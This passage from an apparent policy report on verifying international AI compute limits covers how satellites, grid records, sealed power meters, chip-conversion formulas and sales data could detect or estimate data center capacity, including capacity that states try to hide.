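| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites look adequate for enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. A single site just below the detection floor would need about eight years to reach that limit, and its chips would be obsolete long before then. Enforcing the lower limits in two other proposals would require finding sites that look like hotels from above. A site with 5,000 H100s, which satellites might well miss, would take about two months to reach the 10^25 limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and six days to reach the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues. Even 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24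 limit in a month.

The result for 10^27 FLOP also assumes that all the chips are in one place. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and Google has already trained models across multiple data centers. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 in total. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If splitting the work made the run 30 percent longer, the sites would reach 10^27 FLOP in just over a year. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to accept a slowdown of about that size, although they say they read the research on distributed training only cursorily.

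Technical progress also makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so 10 MW would support roughly ten times as much computing after five years. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Training limits would have to fall accordingly, possibly to levels that satellites can't help enforce.

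China's move to domestic chips has the opposite effect for now. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of those chips would need about 21 MW of IT power. With the mix of chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center in the database, it would need about 8 MW. A hidden Chinese cluster would therefore need more than twice the power and cooling of an American one of the same speed. This difference will shrink if Huawei's chips become more efficient.

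### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

All of these thresholds are for undisguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment, a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide. They consider the potential of concealment very uncertain and say it needs more study.

A state could hide a data center underground, in a building that looks like an ordinary industrial site, or under the sea. Teague and colleagues compare these options in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* and consider the sea the least likely.

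An underwater data center is hard to find once it is running. Light and radar don't reach it, and the sea usually spreads its heat so thinly that any warming at the surface is no larger than natural variation. A microphone might pick up the hum of its transformers, but transformers on ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum too, so the sound would not identify the source.

An underwater data center would be hard to build unnoticed. The pressure vessels would probably come from the few large shipyards able to make them, which satellites can observe. Laying the power cables would require specialized ships. Teague and colleagues estimate that there are perhaps 20 to 30 of these in the world, and commercial ships carry transponders that report their position. Nobody has yet built an underwater data center close to the size needed for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200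 MW. Microsoft's second test capsule, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, drew 240 kW.

Repairs would repeatedly expose such a site. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Not all of them required a technician, but many common faults do, such as a loose or dirty optical connector. Current underwater designs have to be raised to the surface for such repairs. An operator could install many spare parts and connections instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

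Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a state can pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Teague and colleagues regard an ordinary industrial building as the easiest option, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. They think both kinds of site would be easier to detect than an underwater one once running, but much easier to build unnoticed. Seismic sensors could pick up underground machinery, but only from nearby, so they would be more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one.

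### Builders, buyers and people who talk

A data center leaves traces other than its roof. People have to apply for permits, pour concrete, buy chips and hire technicians, and any of them may talk or leave a record.

Some of the best public information about Chinese sites has come this way. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a plan by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. The information came from people familiar with the matter, who also said DeepSeek meant to use the chips to serve its models and had no current plans to train on them. A photograph could not have shown the chips' type, number or purpose. These are still reported plans, and DeepSeek could decide to train on the chips without any change visible from outside.

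Official paperwork can be just as revealing. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarizes another Bloomberg investigation, which found that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved data centers meant to use chips that American rules barred from sale to China. Local officials apparently saw no reason to hide the approvals, but they might be more careful if a treaty made such documents evidence of a violation.

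Different sources are most useful when combined, as they were at Horinger. Satellite images showed that only two of its three zones had enough cooling for AI. Colored streaks on some fans suggested that the blades were turning and the buildings were in use. Epoch AI estimated that another building would open in December, based on a local government announcement in September 2026 that a completion filing had gone through and an August image showing little construction activity.

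Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well, partly because earlier agreements offer strong precedents. They also value these methods because people can testify to things that sensors don't record, such as how a developer trained a model. But a government that hides a data center can also threaten the people who work there. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small sites employ fewer people and attract less publicity. Human sources therefore tend to become scarce at about the same sizes at which cooling becomes hard to see.

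Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods narrows the search more than any one method alone, since a building that looks normal may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Two independent methods that each find half of all hidden sites would together find three quarters. The gain would probably be smaller against a competent adversary, because an owner who disguises the building is likely to disguise the paperwork too.

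By the same arithmetic, splitting a cluster across many sites is risky even when each site is hard to find. Suppose a state spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites, each with a 10 percent chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, the probability that a rival finds at least one site is 88 percent. Finding one may be enough to expose the violation, or at least to justify a challenge inspection.

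Scher and Thiergart nevertheless advise verifiers to concentrate on the chips and treat the search for buildings as a supplement. They argue that a state can hide 5,000 chips fairly easily, but it has to obtain them first, and only a few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, nobody would need to keep searching the whole country. The verifier would still have to find the chips already in circulation when tracking began, which by their July count numbered about 20 million worldwide.

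## Grid records, utility filings and treaty-installed meters

A data center that looks like a warehouse from above still needs electricity, and its supplier normally keeps billing records. These can be far more precise than estimates based on cooling equipment. How much a rival can learn from them depends on its access. Some documents are public, but utilities hold much better data on their own customers, and rivals could go further by agreeing to install meters that both sides trust.

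### Public records in the United States and China

A developer who wants tens of megawatts from the grid has to ask the utility long in advance so that engineers can study whether the lines can carry the load. Some of these interconnection requests become public, at least in outline. Epoch AI found that many of the new loads announced in 2024 by MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, were large data centers. Air-quality permits are often more detailed. Besides the capacity of each generator, an application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

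These filings describe intentions. A developer may send requests to several utilities for one project and build wherever power comes first, or never build at all. In November 2025 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was tracking more than 200 GW of requests from large loads, while its record total demand was about 85 GW. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed that year, is meant to reduce the number of requests by making applicants for new loads of 75 MW or more disclose whether they have a substantially similar request pending elsewhere. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes other measures against speculative projects, including special tariffs for large loads.

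The federal Department of Energy also argues for tracking each project until it enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants the right customers to pay for new power plants, but a verifier could use the same records to learn which requests had turned into data centers.

Almost no official figures exist on how much energy data centers consume. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, acknowledges that no source measures it comprehensively, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). ARI complains in *Information is Power* (2026) that researchers have had to reconstruct consumption from too little primary data. Published estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24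 to 3 watt-hours.

In March, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state and around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The next month EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey.

EIA proposed a national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News reports that it would cover every American data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, and that about 1,400 respondents would file once a year, starting in 2027. The notice doesn't specify whether responding would be mandatory. The survey would include sites with about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size at which satellite searches start to become unreliable. But each response would cover the previous year, and EIA would publish only aggregates, because a confidentiality law protects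 individual responses. A rival government could learn roughly how much electricity American data centers use, but almost nothing about any one of them.

Regulators are also collecting data on bigger sites. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a federally approved register of customers that use 50 MW or more. Utilities, including those in the eastern PJM grid, must report these customers to the register. The article also says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular surveys. It isn't clear how much of the register will be public.

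China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity use for agriculture, industry, services and households. It sometimes also gives a growth rate for information transmission, software and IT services, the category that includes most data centers. EIA's monthly figures are less detailed in this respect because they combine data centers with shops and offices in a single commercial sector.

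China's electricity statistics are still much too coarse to reveal a site. The country's service industries used about 1,800 TWh in 2024. A data center drawing 80 MW all year would use 0.7 TWh, or 0.04 percent of that. Provincial totals narrow the search, but Inner Mongolia, where Huawei and VNET have large AI campuses, also has aluminium smelters that draw hundreds of megawatts each. For individual sites, outsiders depend on scattered local documents, such as the approvals from Xinjiang and Qinghai, which the authorities could stop publishing. An agreement that relied on public records would therefore expose American data centers much more than Chinese ones.

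### Loads that look like computing

Utilities have far better data, because they meter their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that an analyst would look for a load that is high, continuous and flat. An office's demand rises in the morning and drops at night, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips wants them working around the clock, so its demand changes little between day and night.

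The size of an electrical load matters as much as its shape. A typical local distribution line can carry roughly 10 MW, so a customer who wants that much usually needs a dedicated line or substation, and the utility's engineers will know who the customer is. A customer who wants 100 kW gets an ordinary connection on a line shared with many others. The table shows how quickly the number of similar customers grows as the load gets smaller. The similar customers are from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the H100 figures assume about 1 kW per chip, including its share of the server.

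| Continuous load | Approximate H100s | Electricity per year | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 88 GWh | Crypto mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 8.8 GWh | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 kW | 100 | 0.88 GWh | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

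The United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers. If even 1% of one million of them had a flat load, a verifier would have 10,000 buildings to visit. Customers drawing 10 MW or more are few enough to check individually, and most are easy to rule out. A paper mill can be identified by the wood it takes in and the paper it ships out. Smelters and chip factories also run day and night at 10 MW or far more, but an inspector on site would find them hard to mistake for anything else.

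Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish from AI data centers because they are also buildings full of processors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten report that EIA counted 137 mines in the United States in 2024, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average was 75 MW per site, and the largest reached 500 MW. Patterns of power use may help tell the two apart, since miners in Texas often shut down when electricity is expensive, and the owner of a costly AI cluster is less likely to do so. But mines can also become AI data centers. In 2024 the bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to convert some of its capacity to host chips for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. After such a conversion, a utility might notice little change except that the site no longer shuts down when prices are high.

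An owner who expects someone to study the load curve can also put the chips behind another customer's meter. If a state hid a 10 MW cluster at an aluminium smelter that draws 500 MW, the cluster would add only 2 percent to the site's metered electricity use. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so a verifier could estimate how much electricity the smelter should use. But to detect the cluster, the verifier would have to know the smelter's output and efficiency to better than 2 percent, and few outsiders would.

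Comparing a whole country's electricity generation with its recorded consumption is even less likely to reveal a secret data center. China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, and loses roughly 50 GW of that in lines and transformers. A secret site drawing 100 MW would equal one five-hundredth of those losses. An analyst needs data on individual substations and customers, and has to get it from the utility or steal it.

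A government can order its own utilities to hand over their records, so this method suits a state policing its own companies. It is much less suited to monitoring a rival state, which controls its own records. Grid data is also sensitive, because a map of a country's largest loads and the lines that feed them would help anyone planning an attack.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think grid data could nevertheless help expose data centers missing from a state's declarations. They sketch a way for the host state and a rival to compare information without seeing each other's. The host would enter its real grid data into a computer that both sides trust, the rival would enter its own estimates, and the computer would report only whether the two were consistent. They see two remaining problems, which nobody seems to have solved. The rival could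 choose its entries so that the answers revealed parts of the grid, and the host might discover how much the rival's intelligence agencies already knew.

### Electricity made on site

None of these records covers power that a data center generates for itself. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that it was supplying xAI's Colossus with 150 MW. An analyst with only that figure would have badly underestimated the site's power supply, because xAI had also brought in gas turbines.

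An aerial photograph taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site. A volunteer pilot made the flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, which put the turbines' combined capacity at more than 400 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines. The law center argued that none of the turbines had an air permit yet, but the county health department had treated temporary turbines as exempt for up to a year. When the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, the law center released thermal images showing at least 33 giving off heat.

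After the complaints, xAI began dismantling turbines, and in July the county approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites could also have detected the original 35, because gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air intakes and usually stand in neat rows.

The photographs showed equipment that was not listed in any permit, but they did not show how much power Colossus was using. Some turbines may have been spares, and a hot turbine can run at full load or well below it. The case also depended on a free press, an energetic local campaign and open airspace. A state hiding a data center from a rival would probably allow none of these.

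On-site generation is also becoming common. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the new electricity their data centers need, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that such policies will normalize private power plants, so that having one would no longer be a reason for suspicion.

A private power plant still leaves traces. A gas turbine that produces 100 MW at 35 percent efficiency burns about 27,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, so it needs a substantial pipeline, and the gas company meters the supply. Solar panels for a site that size would cover square kilometres. Nuclear power would be the hardest to trace through fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts.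 A state could plausibly run a large cluster from a naval reactor at a closed military base, with no grid connection and no refuelling for years.

### A sealed meter on every feeder

At a declared site, an agreement could replace these indirect estimates with meters on the feeders, the cables that bring power into the site or to one of its halls. A large feeder carries too much current to send through a meter, so engineers fit transformers around the conductor that produce a much smaller current in fixed proportion. The meter multiplies this current by the voltage many times a second and adds up the results to calculate energy.

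Meters for large industrial customers typically store a total every 15 or 30 minutes and are accurate to a few tenths of a percent. If a meter records 25 MWh in 15 minutes, the site drew 100 MW on average. An error of 0.5 percent at that site would be 0.5 MW, enough to hide about 500 H100s. An estimate from cooling equipment, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, could miss tens of thousands of H100s.

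The interval between meter readings matters because violations can be short. Suppose a site that normally draws 80 MW switches on a hidden 10 MW hall for three days, about as long as 10,000 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The hall uses 720 MWh, just over 1 percent of the site's monthly total, and the increase might be mistaken for extra cooling during a warm week. Quarter-hourly readings would show a sudden step of 12 percent. A prohibited run on the site's regular chips, in place of permitted work, might not produce any step.

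*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers several places to measure electricity use. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center. A meter on each power distribution unit, the box that supplies a server, would exclude the cooling plant and measure the computers' use more precisely. Measuring every chip separately would be the most precise, but it might require thousands of new parts at each site, installed between the chips and their power supplies.

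Meter placement affects what an agreement can limit. Feeder meters measure facility power. Under a 100 MW cap on facility power, an owner with a PUE of 1.4 could run 71 MW of computers, while an owner with a PUE of 1.1 could run 91 MW. A cap on IT power would remove that advantage, but the verifier would then need meters inside the building.

#### Keeping the meter honest

A host could cheat by tampering with the meter or bypassing it. A short wire across the transformer's output will make any meter read low, so seals have to cover the transformers and their wiring as well as the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it, with cameras as a second check. The seals can be simple. Harack and colleagues mention using adhesive glitter to give a chip a unique identity, because nobody can reproduce a photographed glitter pattern. Glitter should work equally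 well on a meter cabinet.

Seals don't help if the meter was inaccurate from the start, so inspectors would have to calibrate it against a reference instrument at installation and again at intervals, since components drift. The host, for its part, would worry that the other side had hidden a microphone or transmitter inside. Baker and colleagues would let the host inspect a random sample of the devices, so a verifier who bugged one meter in fifty would run a real risk of being caught.

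A site would need another cable or a generator to bypass the meter. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to search for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the readings with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat. Metering both the feeders and the equipment inside would give a further check. If the feeders bring in 100 MW while the computers use 80 MW and the cooling plant 12 MW, the remaining 8 MW should be going to lights and to losses in transformers and power supplies. If lights and losses normally take 5 MW, either a meter is wrong or something in the building is using an undeclared 3 MW. The utility's billing meter provides another reading to compare, though a host government could falsify it.

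Most of this is ordinary engineering at the level of a feeder, but it is less mature closer to the chips. Baker and colleagues list the sensors among the parts that someone still has to design or find among existing products, and they give no prototype. Harack and colleagues warn that verification hardware may take years because rivals may have to build it together. They point out that work on the equipment that checked Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began years before the treaty was signed. Scher and Thiergart expect sensors for chip activity to take one to three years, partly because factories would have to make so many.

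#### What the readings give away

Very detailed power readings are a security risk for the host. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who samples a chip's power a thousand times a second can extract data from the AI model running on it, even when the chip's other protections are working. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings. A 15-minute total for a feeder combines the electricity use of thousands of chips, so it should not expose the host to this attack.

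From the meter's readings, a rival could still see when a new hall opened, how often the cluster failed and how heavily the owner was using it, and could make a fair estimate of how much computing it was doing. A military user might object to revealing even that. Harack and colleagues would keep the readings secret and analyze them inside a trusted system that passes on only the conclusion. The verifier would then depend on that system as well as on the meter.

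Baker and colleagues propose another solution, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Inspectors would read the meter's log on site while the owner watched, and the meter would never transmit anything. If they came once a month, they might not learn of a three-day run until weeks after it ended. A month of quarter-hourly readings is only about 2,900 numbers, so the two sides could instead agree on a daily message short and plain enough for the host to read in full before sending it.

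#### Draw is not capacity

Even a perfect meter measures only the electricity a site uses, which is usually below its capacity. Sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so an average draw of 80 MW could mean a capacity of 100 to 133 MW. The highest reading of the year sets a minimum for capacity, but no meter will register chips that the owner leaves switched off. An agreement checked by meters could sensibly limit electricity use if each side accepted that the other might be stockpiling idle chips. Otherwise, inspectors would have to enter the sites and count the chips.

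Meters are most useful for checking that a data center is drawing almost no power. If an agreement ordered an emergency shutdown, Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could confirm it from the power draw, knowledge of the generators on site and perhaps thermal images. They rate this as feasible within a year, but caution that shutting down a whole building would also stop any hospital records or banking systems hosted there.

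Scher and Thiergart propose a method called power accounting for sites in normal use. The verifier calculates how much electricity the declared chips should draw and compares this with the meter reading. A large excess would suggest that the owner had left some chips undeclared. They expect the method to be difficult to apply in a building that mixes older chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers, because very different collections of hardware could then draw the same number of megawatts.

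## Converting power into a chip count

An agreement that caps chips needs a number of chips, but satellite images and electricity meters yield megawatts. Epoch AI converts one into the other by dividing a site's power by the power that each chip accounts for:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power the manufacturer lists for one accelerator. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its accelerators, which accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that link them. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 B200 chips.

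That server's specifications also imply a server overhead of 1.53, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of power use in AI data centers. Each watt of chip power therefore corresponds to 1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74 watts of IT power. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for other Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it uses the combined factor of 1.74, although Google, Amazon and Huawei don't build theirs to Nvidia's design.

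The choice between Nvidia designs makes little difference to the chip count. An older Epoch AI database used a factor of 1.82, based on an H100 server, and using that factor would lower the count by about 4 percent. Missing specifications are a bigger problem, since Epoch AI found no published power figures for some Chinese accelerators or for Google's TPU v5p chip.

The formula uses peak IT power, so a verifier starting from a feeder meter must first adjust the readings for cooling and idle time.

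### A 100 MW site with different chips

Stargate Abilene is a good place to start, because its developer disclosed both power and chip numbers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives one building 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 B200s, or 2.06 kW per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 1.18 kW for the chip alone. A site with 100 MW of IT power could then hold:

100,000 kW ÷ (1.18 kW × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 49,000 chips

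Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. By its figures for Abilene, a B200 equals about 2.55 H100s, so the site would have roughly 124,000 H100-equivalents.

The same site could instead hold Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 64 of these chips in a cabinet that uses about 100 kW, or 1.56 kW per chip. That figure already includes the rest of the server, so only the IT overhead remains:

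100,000 kW ÷ (1.56 kW × 1.14) ≈ 56,000 chips

At 8-bit precision the cabinet performs up to 58.8 × 10^15 operations per second, which makes each chip equivalent to about 0.46 of an H100. The site would hold about 15 percent more of these chips than B200s, but they would provide only 26,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the computing capacity it would have with B200s.

The table adds three other chips that a 100 MW site might plausibly contain.

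| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips at 100 MW | H100-equivalents at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.06 kW | 49,000 | 124,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.80 kW | 126,000 | 75,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.37 kW | 73,000 | 56,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.78 kW | 56,000 | 26,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.79 kW | 126,000 | 19,000 |

The Trainium2 row comes from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. In October 2025 the head of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI matches that count to seven buildings with 398 MW. The 910C row is back-calculated from Epoch AI's estimate for Bayin Ulanqab. The H20 is a slower Nvidia chip designed for sale to China under American export rules. Its row combines Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site with a figure of about 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.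 The 910C and H20 rows therefore reflect what Epoch AI assumed about those chips.

Trainium2s and H20s would give almost the same chip count, but the Trainium2s would have four times the computing capacity. This gap matters less for serving models to users, which depends heavily on memory speed. ChinaTalk warns that peak arithmetic speed understates the H20's performance for that purpose.

Ambiguous chip names can cause errors as large as any in the table. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200s, but according to Epoch AI, people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 B200s. An analyst who took them literally would count twice as many chips as there are. Nvidia also tends to advertise speeds that are double the ones Epoch AI counts, because they rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Most AI work doesn't use it. A treaty would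 have to define what counts as a chip and how to measure its speed.

### Why published ratios don't test the formula

Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates imply about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt at New Carlisle and about 1,240 at Abilene. The difference gives a fair idea of how much computing per megawatt can vary between two modern American sites. These estimates can't confirm the conversion from power to chips, because they partly rely on it.

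At most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner's purchases, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and use, and then applies the formula. Dividing the resulting capacity by the power therefore only gives back the assumption about the chip. For example, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* implies 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt in Mississippi, the same ratio as in the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle, which shows that Epoch AI assumed Trainium2s in both places. New Carlisle's overall ratio is higher because the ratio for its two newest buildings is about 1,040, close to what Epoch AI projects for later buildings with Trainium3 chips.

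Using the ownership data as evidence could also be circular, since Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's chips draws partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its data center dataset. The Abilene disclosures and the statement by the head of AWS are better evidence, though his figure of "about 500,000" is a round number and covers all of Indiana.

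Estimates of computing capacity at Google's Omaha site depend heavily on when the chips are assumed to have been bought. The site's three working buildings have the same IT power, but Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, which opened in 2026 and presumably has newer chips. Epoch AI projects about 400,000 for a fifth building in 2028, with no more power than the others. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with those assumed for the third, that building's capacity would nearly triple, but satellite images and power readings might not show any change.

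### From an image to a range

If an analyst knows the chip model, any error in the power estimate produces a proportional error in the chip count. With Epoch AI's 80 percent error factor of 1.4, a 100 MW estimate based on cooling equipment would mean 35,000 to 68,000 B200s, or 88,000 to 173,000 H100-equivalents.

Now suppose that the site belongs to an American cloud company and the analyst considers B200s and Trainium2s equally likely. If the power estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80 percent range becomes:

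- 39,000 to 157,000 chips
- 60,000 to 155,000 H100-equivalents

These ranges extend beyond the two candidates in the table by a factor of about 1.25. Applying the full 1.4 at both ends would exaggerate the uncertainty, because an extreme result requires both the outlying chip and a large error in power.

The chip count is less certain than the computing capacity, with a fourfold range compared with about 2.6-fold. A Trainium2 uses less power than a B200 but is also slower, so the two differences partly cancel in the capacity estimate. At a site like this, power would be a better check on a cap in H100-equivalents than on a cap in chips.

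For a Chinese site, three plausible candidates are the H20, the 910C and the 950DT. If they are equally likely, the same calculation gives 47,000 to 145,000 chips and 16,000 to 64,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity range is now fourfold because these chips differ more in computing per watt. The range also excludes smuggled chips. A 100 MW site full of smuggled B200s would have 124,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the top of the range.

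Adding up estimates for many sites would reduce the error from power more than the error from chip type, because an analyst who is wrong about which Huawei chips were available in a given year will probably make the same mistake at every site that opened that year.

### Why Chinese sites are harder

The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling equipment that the campus's four AI buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's database entry multiplies this by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, to get about 216 MW. Three of the buildings, which account for 170 MW of that total, were already operating. If Huawei keeps its own racks full, the correction is wrong and the site has almost a third more chips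 than Epoch AI's figure implies.

Cottier and Bye also had to infer the type of chip. They used estimates of Huawei's sales, assumed four months from sale to deployment, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these make 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The error in power alone would give a 90 percent interval of roughly 53,000 to 125,000.

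As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold in time to be installed there by August. That share is plausible for Huawei's flagship campus, but 6 or 20 percent would also be plausible.

The specifications are another source of doubt. Tom's Hardware lists the 910C's power as 350 watts and the peak draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 of these chips, as about 559 kW. Multiplying 350 watts by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 would put 164,000 chips in a 100 MW site. Dividing the system's peak draw by its number of chips gives 1.46 kW per chip, which would put only 69,000 in the same site. The lower count is much more credible, because at 350 watts each the accelerators would use less than a quarter of the system's power, compared with 57 percent of IT power in Nvidia's GB200 design. An analyst who had only the chip's listed power could not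 detect this problem.

Epoch AI's own estimates for the 910C also differ somewhat between sites. They imply about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Bayin Ulanqab and 480 at Horinger, and Horinger has too few 910Bs to explain the difference.

In China, unlike at Omaha, newer hardware doesn't necessarily provide more computing per megawatt. By the table's figures, the 950DT provides less than half as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the older 910C. Epoch AI expects a building at Horinger with 950DTs to add 135 MW in 2028 but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. That number is low partly because the unit doesn't account for the 950DT's ability to compute almost twice as fast with 4-bit numbers. Even so, an analyst who assumed that a later opening date meant faster chips would overestimate the building's 8-bit capacity.

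Even the name "950DT" covers several products. Lockwood, who collects specifications of AI hardware, lists three versions with different numbers of working cores and two sizes of memory. The fastest version's peak 8-bit speed is about 12 percent higher than that of the chips in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet.

Export controls sometimes help identify a site's chips by ruling some out. In a report on a gigawatt data center for the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tom's Hardware noted that the source hadn't named the chip supplier. But Z.ai has had no legal access to Nvidia chips since January 2025, and its recent training history suggests the supplier is Huawei. The compute estimate still depends heavily on which Huawei chip the site uses. If the gigawatt is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the site has about 714 MW for computers, enough for 910Cs equivalent to roughly 400,000 H100s or 950DTs equivalent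 to roughly 190,000.

### What would narrow the range most

Learning the chip type would cut the range for capacity at the Chinese site from fourfold to twofold. Learning the server model would help more, because it reveals both the chip type and how many chips share a known amount of power. It would also prevent the confusion over the 910C's 350 watts. Neither would reduce the factor of 1.4 in the power estimate.

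A purchase record that lists the site, the chip and the quantity would narrow the range most, if the chips went there. The analyst could then skip the power estimate and run the formula in reverse to check whether the building can support the order. Epoch AI considers power estimates based on known chips more trustworthy than those based on cooling equipment, but harder to obtain.

DeepSeek's reported plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia shows how large the benefit could be. Those chips would equal about 74,000 H100s and need about 285 MW of IT power. According to TechNode, they would fill only part of a planned gigawatt-scale site, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If the buildings were finished before the chips arrived, an analyst might convert a gigawatt of facility power into 950DTs, again with a peak PUE of 1.4. That would give about 400,000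 chips, two and a half times the reported minimum.

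## Customs, trade and sales records as evidence of chip counts

Most AI chips leave records long before anyone installs them, because designers report revenue to investors, customs officers log shipments and buyers publish financial accounts. A few companies design nearly all of these chips and factories in Taiwan make most of them, so nearly every chip has crossed a border to reach its user. This is changing as China moves to domestic chips.

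### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts its chip count with what chip designers tell investors. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits the reported revenue among products, then divides each product's revenue by an estimated average price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them.

A chip count estimated from sales value depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. ChinaTalk puts the number at about 1.5 million, which implies an average price of about $12,000. At $10,000 each, the same sum would buy 1.8 million chips.

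Epoch AI then has to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share. On this basis, Epoch AI assigns 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft and about 13 percent to Meta. It also corrects for discounts. If large buyers pay 5 to 10 percent less than others, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than they would at the average price.

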